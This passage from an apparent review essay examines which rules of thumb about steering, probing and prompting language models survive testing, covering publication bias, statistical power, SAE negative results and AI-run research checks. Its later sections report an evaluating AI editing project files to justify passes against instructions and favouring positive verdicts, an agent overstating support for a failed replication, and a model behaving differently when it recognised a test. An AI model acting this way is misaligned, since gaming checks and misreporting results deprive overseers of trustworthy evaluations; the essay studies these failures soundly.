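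The second idea is that finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect, and editing the weights there changed the model's answer.

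*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) compared where tracing located each fact with how well edits worked at different layers, and found almost no relationship. Knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did. The editing method still worked, but the findings did not support using tracing to choose the layer.

High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In Billa's experiments, a probe classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. The position where information appears can also be misleading. Ortu and colleagues found factual information at the subject's position in GPT-2 small, but Dotsinski and colleagues suspect this was because so many of the product names in the prompts contained the answer.

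### What predicts survival?

Twenty-nine rules are too few to separate the possible causes statistically, but among the tested steering and probing rules, recommendations held up more often than general beliefs. Nine of the twelve rules that recommend a setting or a procedure, such as a layer or a number of pairs, held up. None of the eight general beliefs did, including the beliefs that more strength gives more effect and that SAE features make better probes. This is partly because a recommendation only has to be a sensible place to start to hold up, while a general belief has to be true nearly everywhere.

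#### Model families and model age

A result from one or two model families is weak evidence about other families. Three steering methods had each looked good on a handful of models before Da Silva and colleagues retested them on up to 36.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could carry over from one model to another in the first place. Two models might have parts that do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. Trott tested the second and third possibilities with attention heads that look at the previous token. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is

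R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i−1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each that differed in their random seed.

The heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 2 billion tokens of training. Their location was much less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. If the layer varies between runs of the same small model, a rule that names a layer is unlikely to fit every model family. However, the study covers one simple kind of head in very small models, and it measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

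Whether a concept can be steered at all seems to transfer better between models. Billa found that logit-lens scores from the small Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer well in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. By contrast, the best layer for reading geography answers was the last one in Gemma-2-2B but about 80% of the way through Llama.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools could find the relevant parts again in each new model, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike. That is a fair answer for a science of language models, but someone who only needs a layer that works for their purpose can reasonably rerun the search for each new model if it takes two hours.

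Model age also matters, and published research usually lags behind the newest models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They scored each paper's best model on an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, which is more than the roughly 8 points that separate Claude Opus 4.5 from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lag is growing by about 4 points a year.

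The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers say when they ran their tests. For those that don't, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

According to the audit, a finding isn't wrong just because the model tested was old. The audit also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the frontier. For prompting tips, not knowing whether a model's reasoning mode was on may matter more than the model's age, because that setting largely determines whether "think step by step" can help. Only 21% of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode reported the setting.

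#### Baselines

Several of the contradicted rules rank one method above another, and they failed when researchers put real effort into the lower-ranked one. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on *AxBench*, sees this as a wider problem in interpretability research. He argues that the field rushed into sparse autoencoders in 2024 without a record of successes to justify it, and that the Golden Gate Claude demonstration included no comparison with simply prompting the model. Researchers also tend to adjust an autoencoder until it finds the features they expected, which weakens the claim that it discovers concepts unaided.

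Potts is almost as critical of causal methods, his own group's speciality. Researchers who try an intervention at every layer with a powerful enough method may find apparent structure even in a random network. He recommends comparing results against random networks and testing whether they extend to new cases. He accepts that benchmarks can tie a young field to old ideas, but worries that without them researchers focus on whatever is fashionable.

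Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend sparse autoencoders against the *AxBench* result. They thought the features had been badly labelled, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by checking which features were active on which posts, kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores for several sites came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

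The reply shows that poor labels explain some of the original failure. It is less helpful to someone who starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept the ones that matched a tag well. The simpler labels also raised prompting's score, so comparing the new steering scores with the old LoRA score favors steering. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that steering nearly caught up with prompting at getting the concept into the text, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. Even so, they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

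#### A setting or a way to find one

A method for finding a setting should presumably stay useful longer than any particular setting. The table has too few cases to confirm this, because only two of its rules describe a search (trying layers around 75% depth, and doubling or halving the strength). Both held, but with low and very low grades. Function vectors provide better evidence, since they worked for many more combinations of model and task once researchers searched for the best settings.

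But a search can also fail badly. Billa's method, which picks the layer with the highest logit-lens score, beat the fixed choice of the second-to-last layer on arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B. On geography it picked the last layer, which gave 0.1% of the best possible effect, far less than the fixed choice. Khan and colleagues had a similar problem with a shortcut that uses how crowded the directions around an SAE feature are to predict how much strength the feature needs. In Gemma-2-2B, the prediction worked best at layer 22 and had no value two layers later. Steering a few prompts at the chosen layer and at a neighbouring one is worth doing before relying on such a method, and would have exposed the geography failure immediately.

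## What does it mean when the literature says nothing?

Two of the 31 rules judged so far have no published test behind them, and the same is probably true of most practitioner folklore. It is tempting to read that gap in whichever way suits one's opinion. People who like a rule can point out that nobody has refuted it, and people who dislike it can point out that nobody has confirmed it. Papers that do exist cause a similar confusion, because "no significant effect" can describe the result of a strong test or a feeble one. Four situations are worth keeping apart:

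| Situation | What a search finds | What follows for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | Nothing | Nothing |
| Someone looked but didn't publish | Nothing | Depends on which results people tend to publish |
| Someone published an inconclusive test | "No significant effect" | Very little |
| Someone published a negative result | "No significant effect", with a test strong enough to find one | The rule fails under the conditions tested |

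### How silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far a fruitless search should move someone's opinion. Let p be the probability they gave the rule before searching, c the chance that a true rule would have been confirmed in print by now, and r the chance that a false one would have been refuted. If published tests always reach the right answer, silence has a probability of 1 − c when the rule is true and 1 − r when it is false, so

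P(true | silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

With the invented figures p = 0.6, c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the other term in the denominator is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the result is 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45. Silence lowers the probability that the rule is true, from 0.6 in this example, because a true rule would quite likely have led to a paper, while a false one would probably have gone unmentioned.

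If nobody has tested the rule, c and r are both zero and the probability stays at 0.6. Usually a reader doesn't know whether anyone has tested it. If there is an even chance that someone has, whether or not the rule is true, c and r are both halved and the probability is 0.54.

Silence can also be evidence for a rule. Mitra advises against steering facts or complex reasoning. Getting it to work reliably would make a good paper, whereas one more failure would hardly be worth writing up. Swapping the two figures, so that c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, raises the probability that the rule is right from 0.6 to 0.73. For steering a band of layers at once, as Vogel's code does, neither result would make much of a paper, so silence is almost no evidence either way.

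All of this depends on the search. If a test was published under a different name for the same technique, the searcher can miss it and wrongly conclude that no test has been published. The values of c and r are also guesses, but it is often easier to guess which one is larger, and that is enough to determine the direction.

### When a test is too small to tell

A test that finds no effect is a negative result only if it could have found one. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a researcher wants to know whether a prompting tip changes that. With n answers in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

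1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The margin of error is about 10 points either way for 150 questions and about 2 points for 4,500 independent answers. If the smaller test finds no difference, the tip could still be raising or lowering scores by 8 points, so the test can't show that the tip is useless.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the tip raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, a comparison on 150 questions has about a 16% chance of a statistically significant result. About five in six such studies would therefore find no significant effect, even though the tip works. Raising the power to the conventional 80% takes about 1,250 questions per condition.

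These figures assume that every answer is independent of the others. Asking 150 questions 30 times each also produces 4,500 answers, but a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again, so repeats add less than new questions would. A common correction is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 4,500 answers are worth about 290 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2 points to more than 7. Asking the same questions with and without the tip usually wins back some precision, because a hard question then lowers both scores. The 2024 prompting replication is a real case of such dependence, since its six models all answered the same 750 tasks.

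Showing that a tip is useless requires an equivalence test, which assumes the tip has an effect that matters unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the tip helps by 3 points or more and one to rule out that it hurts by that much. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as getting a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −3 and +3.

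Suppose the observed gain is half a point. With 4,500 independent answers, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so the tip makes no useful difference. With 150 answers, it runs from −8.2 to 9.2, so the result is inconclusive.

Most AI experiments don't need human volunteers, so large samples are easier to get than in psychology or medicine. Yet Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that many publication venues have no requirements or guidance on sample size. A strong negative result can also help people who still believe in the effect. The editorial *Registered Reports* notes that when a high-powered replication unexpectedly fails, a difference from the original study that had seemed irrelevant may mark a limit of the effect.

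### How much goes unpublished?

Journals review a Registered Report and decide whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 randomly sampled ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

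If hypotheses in ordinary research were no better than those in Registered Reports, 56 of every 100 would fail. For 96% of published results to be successes, only two to four of those failures could be published as failures. The rest would have stayed unpublished or been turned into successes through flexible analysis. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they are less sure of. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias in Registered Reports, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the difference in success rates.

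Some results never reach a journal because nobody writes them up. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Franco and colleagues which found that about two thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments were never written up. Lee wants more failures published, partly because AI research tools learn from the same one-sided record, but would first sort them into flawed studies, sound null results, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two they are.

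McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied a field closer to language models, using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles they found that made this comparison, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some compared a quick, rough machine learning answer with a slow, precise standard one, although the standard method can also give quick, rough answers. Others chose an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

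McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing results. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of solver, are known to be slower than standard methods on fluid-related equations. In a random sample of 60 articles using these networks, five mentioned relative speed or computation required in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods. Researchers seem to report speed mainly when the result is favorable. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and they don't extend their conclusions beyond fluid-related equations.

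Nobody seems to have made a similar count for steering or probing, but in early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues remarked on the "surprisingly few negative results" about whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Their forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests one reason. They repeatedly believed promising results for SAEs at first, but the results vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, so a team that stopped a little earlier would have had a positive result to publish.

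In a literature like this, researchers are far more likely to publish a confirmation that a new method works than a refutation. Finding nothing published about such a claim should therefore lower confidence in it, as in the first set of invented figures. Famous prompting tips may be different, because debunking one attracts attention.

### Secrecy and forum posts

Much work on language models takes place inside companies that have commercial reasons not to publish it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on releasing research. According to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, covering the same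 story, reports that researchers said the company had held back work on weaker performance by Google's own models and on weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, DeepMind responded that the changes spare researchers wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

Outside evaluators face limits too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators may publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

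Many smaller companies publish almost nothing. Xu Yue (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports that the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team searched for papers and preprints led by staff of 317 private AI companies that had been worth over a billion dollars. More than half of the companies had none. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told Xu that AI companies gain little from disclosure, whereas a drug company can patent what it publishes.

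None of these reports concerns rules of thumb about steering or prompting. If secrecy hides confirmations and refutations equally, the lack of published results is less informative. It would be worse if secrecy mainly hid unflattering results, because the published results would then be misleading too.

Some results are public but hard to find. The count by Ioannidis's team left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has used forum posts to share small investigations, replications and negative results that it said "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper".

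Some results are even harder to find because they are described in comments. A commenter on a later post by the same team recalled testing several kinds of direction in 2023. Linear probes classified well, but their directions didn't work for steering, while the difference of means did well at both. These results bear directly on the rule to detect with logistic regression and intervene with the difference of means. The commenter said they were published only as one figure in a paper on representation engineering, and regretted not giving them a paper of their own.

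A search of preprints alone, like the one on contrast pairs, would miss all of this.

### Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs

The post with that comment is a good example of an informative negative result. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that people outside interpretability research care about. The detector also had to cope with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

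They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

The team trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some test prompts were harder than they looked. For instance, a request to put a harmful text into capital letters counted as harmless because the model didn't have to act on the text.

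The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data well. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

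Another experiment helped explain the failure. A linear probe trained on approximate activations reconstructed from an SAE's features lost less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probe needed.

This result is more informative than a failed attempt because the linear probe's success showed that the information was present in the activations, the dataset was fairly large, and the team tried several ways of improving the SAEs before giving up. The test was limited by its baseline of 0.999, which an SAE probe could at best have tied. But the team had said in advance that coming close in a different way would also count in SAEs' favour.

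The one use of SAEs was to reveal that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the combined evidence led the team to cut back its basic research on SAEs. The team kept SAEs as a tool and turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive.

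Google DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted a broader policy of testing ideas on concrete tasks and starting with the simplest method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team made slow progress in 2024 because it judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. One of its examples is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test. The best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat.

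#### Replies

One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the linear probe learns what people mean by harmful intent from human labels, while an SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept. Predicting whether the model would refuse a prompt would have been a better test of whether the SAE had found that concept. The objection has some force, and the post acknowledges that, in hindsight, it is unclear whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe. But the practical conclusion stands, because someone who needs a filter for harmful requests needs the human concept.

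Sam Marks, who also studies SAEs, agreed in the comments that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should change their minds, though he had never relied on that hope himself. He thinks interpretability is most valuable for overseeing a model's reasoning where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. One example is removing a known bias from a classifier without labelled examples of the bias, which a linear probe would need. Marks conceded that a simple method of deleting words had also worked well on his own demonstration of this, which made him less confident that the interpretability approach would succeed on harder cases. In his follow-up post, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he nevertheless supports the team's general approach, arguing that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy one, is evidence that an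 insight about a model is real.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but limit them to tasks where researchers named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it or steer toward it. SAEs have done better at finding concepts that researchers had not named, such as what makes people click on a news headline. This pattern fits the DeepMind team's experience with the question marks, but Peng and colleagues identified it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested against baselines as strong as the ones that beat SAEs at detection.

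## Can AI systems do the checking?

AI systems can already do much of the work of checking a rule of thumb, but they make mistakes that someone has to look for. One way to check a claim is to compare it with existing papers, which takes minutes but can settle only what those papers cover. Running an experiment takes hours or days, but it can also test claims that no paper has addressed.

### An AI audit of 33 claims

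W. Phillip Moore (2026), in *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?*, describes a protocol for having an AI check the claims in researched articles. A simple request to research a topic left out most of what a careful researcher does, so Moore combined the useful parts of nine sets of standards. The protocol is based mainly on the US intelligence community's directive for analysts, which gives each probability word a range ("likely" means 55% to 80%). Its reasons for raising or lowering confidence come from GRADE. For each claim, the AI must write down competing hypotheses, look for evidence against each of them, log its searches, rate its sources and audit its own process.

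In March 2026, Moore had an AI check 33 claims from an article on prompt engineering. The check took just under 20 minutes. This was one person's experiment, but its logs are detailed enough to show where the checking went right and wrong.

The AI caught several misattributed findings. The article said that Wharton's research group had shown that expert roles make answers less accurate, and that the work came from a 2024 conference. The AI found that the work was a technical report, and that the group had found no reliable improvement from expert roles, rather than a loss of accuracy. It also noticed that a second finding, which the article attributed to "the same" research, came from a separate report.

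The AI also made mistakes, such as confirming the article's claim that users prefer sycophantic answers by about 50%. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They measured preference separately in two experiments, where participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

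The AI also wrongly objected to the article's statement that Wharton's researchers had found no reliable effect from telling a model that a question is important to one's career. The AI said a different group had studied that phrase, but Wharton's researchers had also tested it in their report on tips and threats.

The audit's totals add up to 32 because the summary counts seven claims as "likely" and then lists eight. The label is also misleading, because for the conference claim "likely" referred to the hypothesis that the claim was only partly correct, but the summary counts that claim as "confirmed with caveats". An April run on related articles had a similar error. It reported 25 of 28 claims as confirmed, but its breakdown adds up to 23.

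Some of these errors probably occurred because the AI read too little. It used one source per claim and, according to its log, ran 24 searches but retrieved only ten pages. It therefore judged most of the 33 sources from search results alone.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes the failure in the sycophancy example, where a citation is real but doesn't support the claim. It attributes this to similarity search, which ranks passages highly if they are on the same topic as the claim, whether or not they support it. Moore had run into a related problem when an AI found the correct article but described an audience member in it as a panellist. The self-audit missed the error because every step except the reading had been correct. Moore's solution was an extra step in which the AI rereads each source and compares it with what the assessment says. The March audit's list of self-checks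 doesn't include that step.

### Checking the checker

The measured accuracy of AI literature checks depends on how much of the job a test covers. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a competition on verifying scientific claims, combined several models and scored 96.2% accuracy on pairs of claims in the development set. On the official test, it came first in three categories and tied for first in the fourth.

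Results are lower when a system has to find its sources and write a report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks of such systems. In one from 2025, the cited page supported the claim in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the system. In one from 2026, based on 100 tasks from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower 2026 scores don't mean that systems got worse. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

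A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models with human experts on 84 false health claims. Qwen3-32B gave the most correct verdicts, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to the experts'. The study recommends leaving final judgments to people, because telling a valid alternative argument from an irrelevant one often takes expertise. But *DeepFact* (2026) found domain experts unreliable at labelling the claims in AI research reports, and proposes reference answers that people or AI systems can challenge with better evidence.

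As *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out, evaluations often report how many citations hold up without asking whether the checker is reliable. The remedy is to try the checker on claims whose answers are already known. Let s be the share of true claims it confirms and f the share of false claims it confirms. If it confirms a share A of a new batch, the share of the batch that is really true is

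t = (A − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a checker confirms 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and it confirms 80% of a batch. Then t, the share of claims in the batch that are true, is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, and roughly one in seven of the confirmed claims is false. Calculating either figure requires f, the rate at which the checker confirms false claims.

Measuring both numbers requires testing the checker on both true and false claims. The health study had only false ones, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The number of test claims matters too. A checker that catches all five planted errors could still miss up to 45% of errors in general, at 95% confidence. If it catches 30 out of 30, that limit falls to about 10%.

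The test can be faulty. *SciTrue* reports that the order of the released data revealed the right answers and that its own program had a bug.

Some of the mistakes in the March audit have simple fixes. An ordinary program can add up the totals, and the AI can work from the full paper instead of a search result. The citation checker in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, gives a model one statement and the PDF of the cited paper, with instructions to use nothing else and to choose one of five verdicts, from "supported" to "unrelated". To limit the cost, it checks at most ten statements per paper.

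### Running the code

A literature checker can't run an experiment when papers are missing or disagree, as *DeepFact* acknowledges. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that judges interpretability research by examining the code and running it. Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. People wrote the other ten, which included the code for function vectors and for Meng and colleagues' method of editing facts.

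The system goes through a list of pass-or-fail checks in three areas:

- For coherence, it compares the conclusions with the recorded results and the code with the plan. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter and come with some measure of uncertainty.
- For reproducibility, it runs the code. A fresh session then repeats the experiment from the plan and the code, without seeing the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. The new results have to fall within 5% of the old ones.
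- For generalisability, it gets up to three tries to find a new model or new data on which the finding holds.

One successful example is enough to pass the last check, so a method can pass it and still fail on most models.

Three of the researchers evaluated the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. Their judgments matched the system's more than 80% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most checks end in a pass. If two judges each passed 76% of the items at random, they would agree about 64% of the time. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the system scores roughly 0.5. Versions of the system that read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreed with the researchers only about 45% of the time, mostly because they marked too many items as failed.

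The system found 67 of the 87 problems that the human evaluators found, plus 51 that they missed. Some of the problems can't be seen from the text alone. One project's report gave a correlation of 0.66, but rerunning the analysis gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. In another project, human evaluators criticised an unexplained switch to a different model, and the code showed that the switch happened automatically when the first model failed to load.

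The human evaluators found 20 problems that the system missed. For instance, in a project on multilingual instructions, the report presented one neuron's effect as an average over the whole task, even though it came from translation alone.

#### Where execution failed

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Most of the problems were errors in running the code, including missing packages, models that wouldn't load, and arrays of the wrong shape when the code accessed the residual stream or the attention heads. Agents often fixed these errors a few lines later, so a failed check doesn't mean that the finding is false. The scoring was also strict, since an item had to pass in all three runs. Using the majority result instead raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%.

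The evaluating AI also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. They also noticed that it tended to avoid negative verdicts, using any ambiguity in the checklist to pass an item. Someone testing a favourite rule with such a system can expect errors in the rule's favour.

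### Starting from the claim alone

Testing folklore is harder than rerunning a project because there is usually no code to rerun. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this situation. They gave three AI systems only the claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and the systems had to design and run their own experiments. The researchers' own system, also called Mechanist, has a library of 32 analysis methods with instructions and common failure modes. The baselines were Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research.

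Three human experts rated how reliable each experiment was. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower and AI Scientist 31 to 38 points lower. Many of AI Scientist's runs failed because dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts used up its budget before the real experiment began. These scores don't measure how many of the 16 claims held up.

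Claude Code made mistakes that human researchers also make when studying steering. One experiment called for a particular method, but Claude Code used the standard one based on contrast pairs. It also used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. Either shortcut could make a correct claim look false.

Safety was the weakest of the topics for which Wang and colleagues give exact scores, with Mechanist at 67.4% and Claude Code at 48.2%. Like the human experts, AI judges ranked Mechanist first, but they saw smaller gaps between the systems, perhaps because they missed subtler errors. One criterion slightly favours confirming the original paper, because it requires a plausible explanation only for results that differ.

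### Learning from a literature short of failures

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, objects that AI systems learn from a published record that leaves out many failures, and so learn to expect success. The paper measures the distortion as

Δ = P(presented as a success) − P(true)

for published hypotheses. In psychology, with about 92% presented as successes and 36% surviving replication, Δ is 0.56. Chauhan argues that an automated research system then makes matters worse in three steps. It retrieves mostly positive papers, turns them into a tidy story, and has another model reward the story for sounding confident and new.

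One example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. A large replication in 2016 found little support for it. An AI that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a new treatment based on the effect and support it with real citations.

Chauhan puts the combined distortion at 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 2.18. These factors are guesses based on related studies, since nobody has measured them in a working system. If each were 1.1, the product would be 1.33. The product also can't literally multiply the gap, because 0.56 × 2.18 is 1.22 and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Chauhan accepts this and calls it an index. One study that Chauhan cites offers more direct evidence that models overlook corrections. In it, ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problems. That model is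 now old, and none of the evidence concerns steering or probing.

AI systems could supply the missing failures by making replication easier, and Chauhan grants that AI could improve reproducibility and make exploration easier. A script computes the same accuracy whatever the model has read, but the model still chooses the experiment and interprets the result. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, an AI agent was replicating a well-known finding about a small group of model components. In its test, those components scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, but its report said that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the original conclusion from training.

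Replication by AI is therefore much more convincing if someone sets the criterion for success beforehand and an ordinary program applies it. Failed replications also need to be shared. Chauhan proposes databases, searchable by AI systems, that record each null result with its hypothesis, method and effect size. Without such records, one AI can cite another's untested claim, and the citation can later look like independent confirmation.

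### What is now cheap to test

The easiest rules to test have a clear outcome and need only a model that anyone can run. The effort ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Kind of rule | Example | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|
| A prompting tip, scored against known answers | Repeat the prompt | Low |
| A steering setting on a small open model | Steer a band of layers at once | Low |
| A way of building probes from labelled data | Read the last token | Low |
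| A claim about models in general | A method that worked on a few models works on others | Moderate to high |
| A rule that requires training new SAEs | A newer SAE design makes better probes | High |
| A claim about what people prefer | Users like flattering answers | High |
| A claim that something can't be done | Don't steer facts | No single test settles it |

In a few days, an agent could probably run the missing test of steering a band of layers. It would steer several behaviours at thirteen layers and at the best single layer, tune the strength for each, and score the behaviour and the quality of the text. The scoring needs the most human attention, because a model usually does the grading and someone has to check its grades against a sample of human grades.

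The resources needed also depend on the method. In Wang and colleagues' library, the logit lens and its relatives need few resources because they require no labelled data. Swapping activations one at a time gives stronger evidence but can take a lot of compute, so researchers often narrow down the candidates first with a quicker method. SAEs take a lot of compute to train but little to use afterwards.

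General claims take longer to test because each behaviour has to be tested on each model. At Mitra's rate of two hours for one behaviour on one small model, testing ten behaviours on 14 models would take 280 hours, or about 12 days, on one graphics processor. An agent can do that without much human time, but larger models need more hardware, and only the developers of closed models can test rules about those models' activations.

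Rules about people have to be tested with human participants. Cheng and colleagues analysed data from 1,604 participants to study how flattery affects users, and they had to screen out more than half of the people they recruited for their second experiment.

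## What do skilled practitioners know that papers leave out?

Skilled practitioners know about settings, failed attempts and warning signs that papers leave out, so a newcomer or an AI agent can follow a published method faithfully and still fail. Some of this knowledge is easy to write down once somebody asks for it. The rest is harder to write down, and philosophers and sociologists have long studied it as tacit knowledge.

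The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell", which Dennis (2013) quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how they stay upright. Polanyi also had a political aim. He feared state planning of science and argued that only successful researchers could understand and manage science.

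### The laser that wouldn't lase

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory.

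Collins explained one cause of the failures in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). Anyone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Even a correct circuit diagram doesn't show wire length, so someone who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long.

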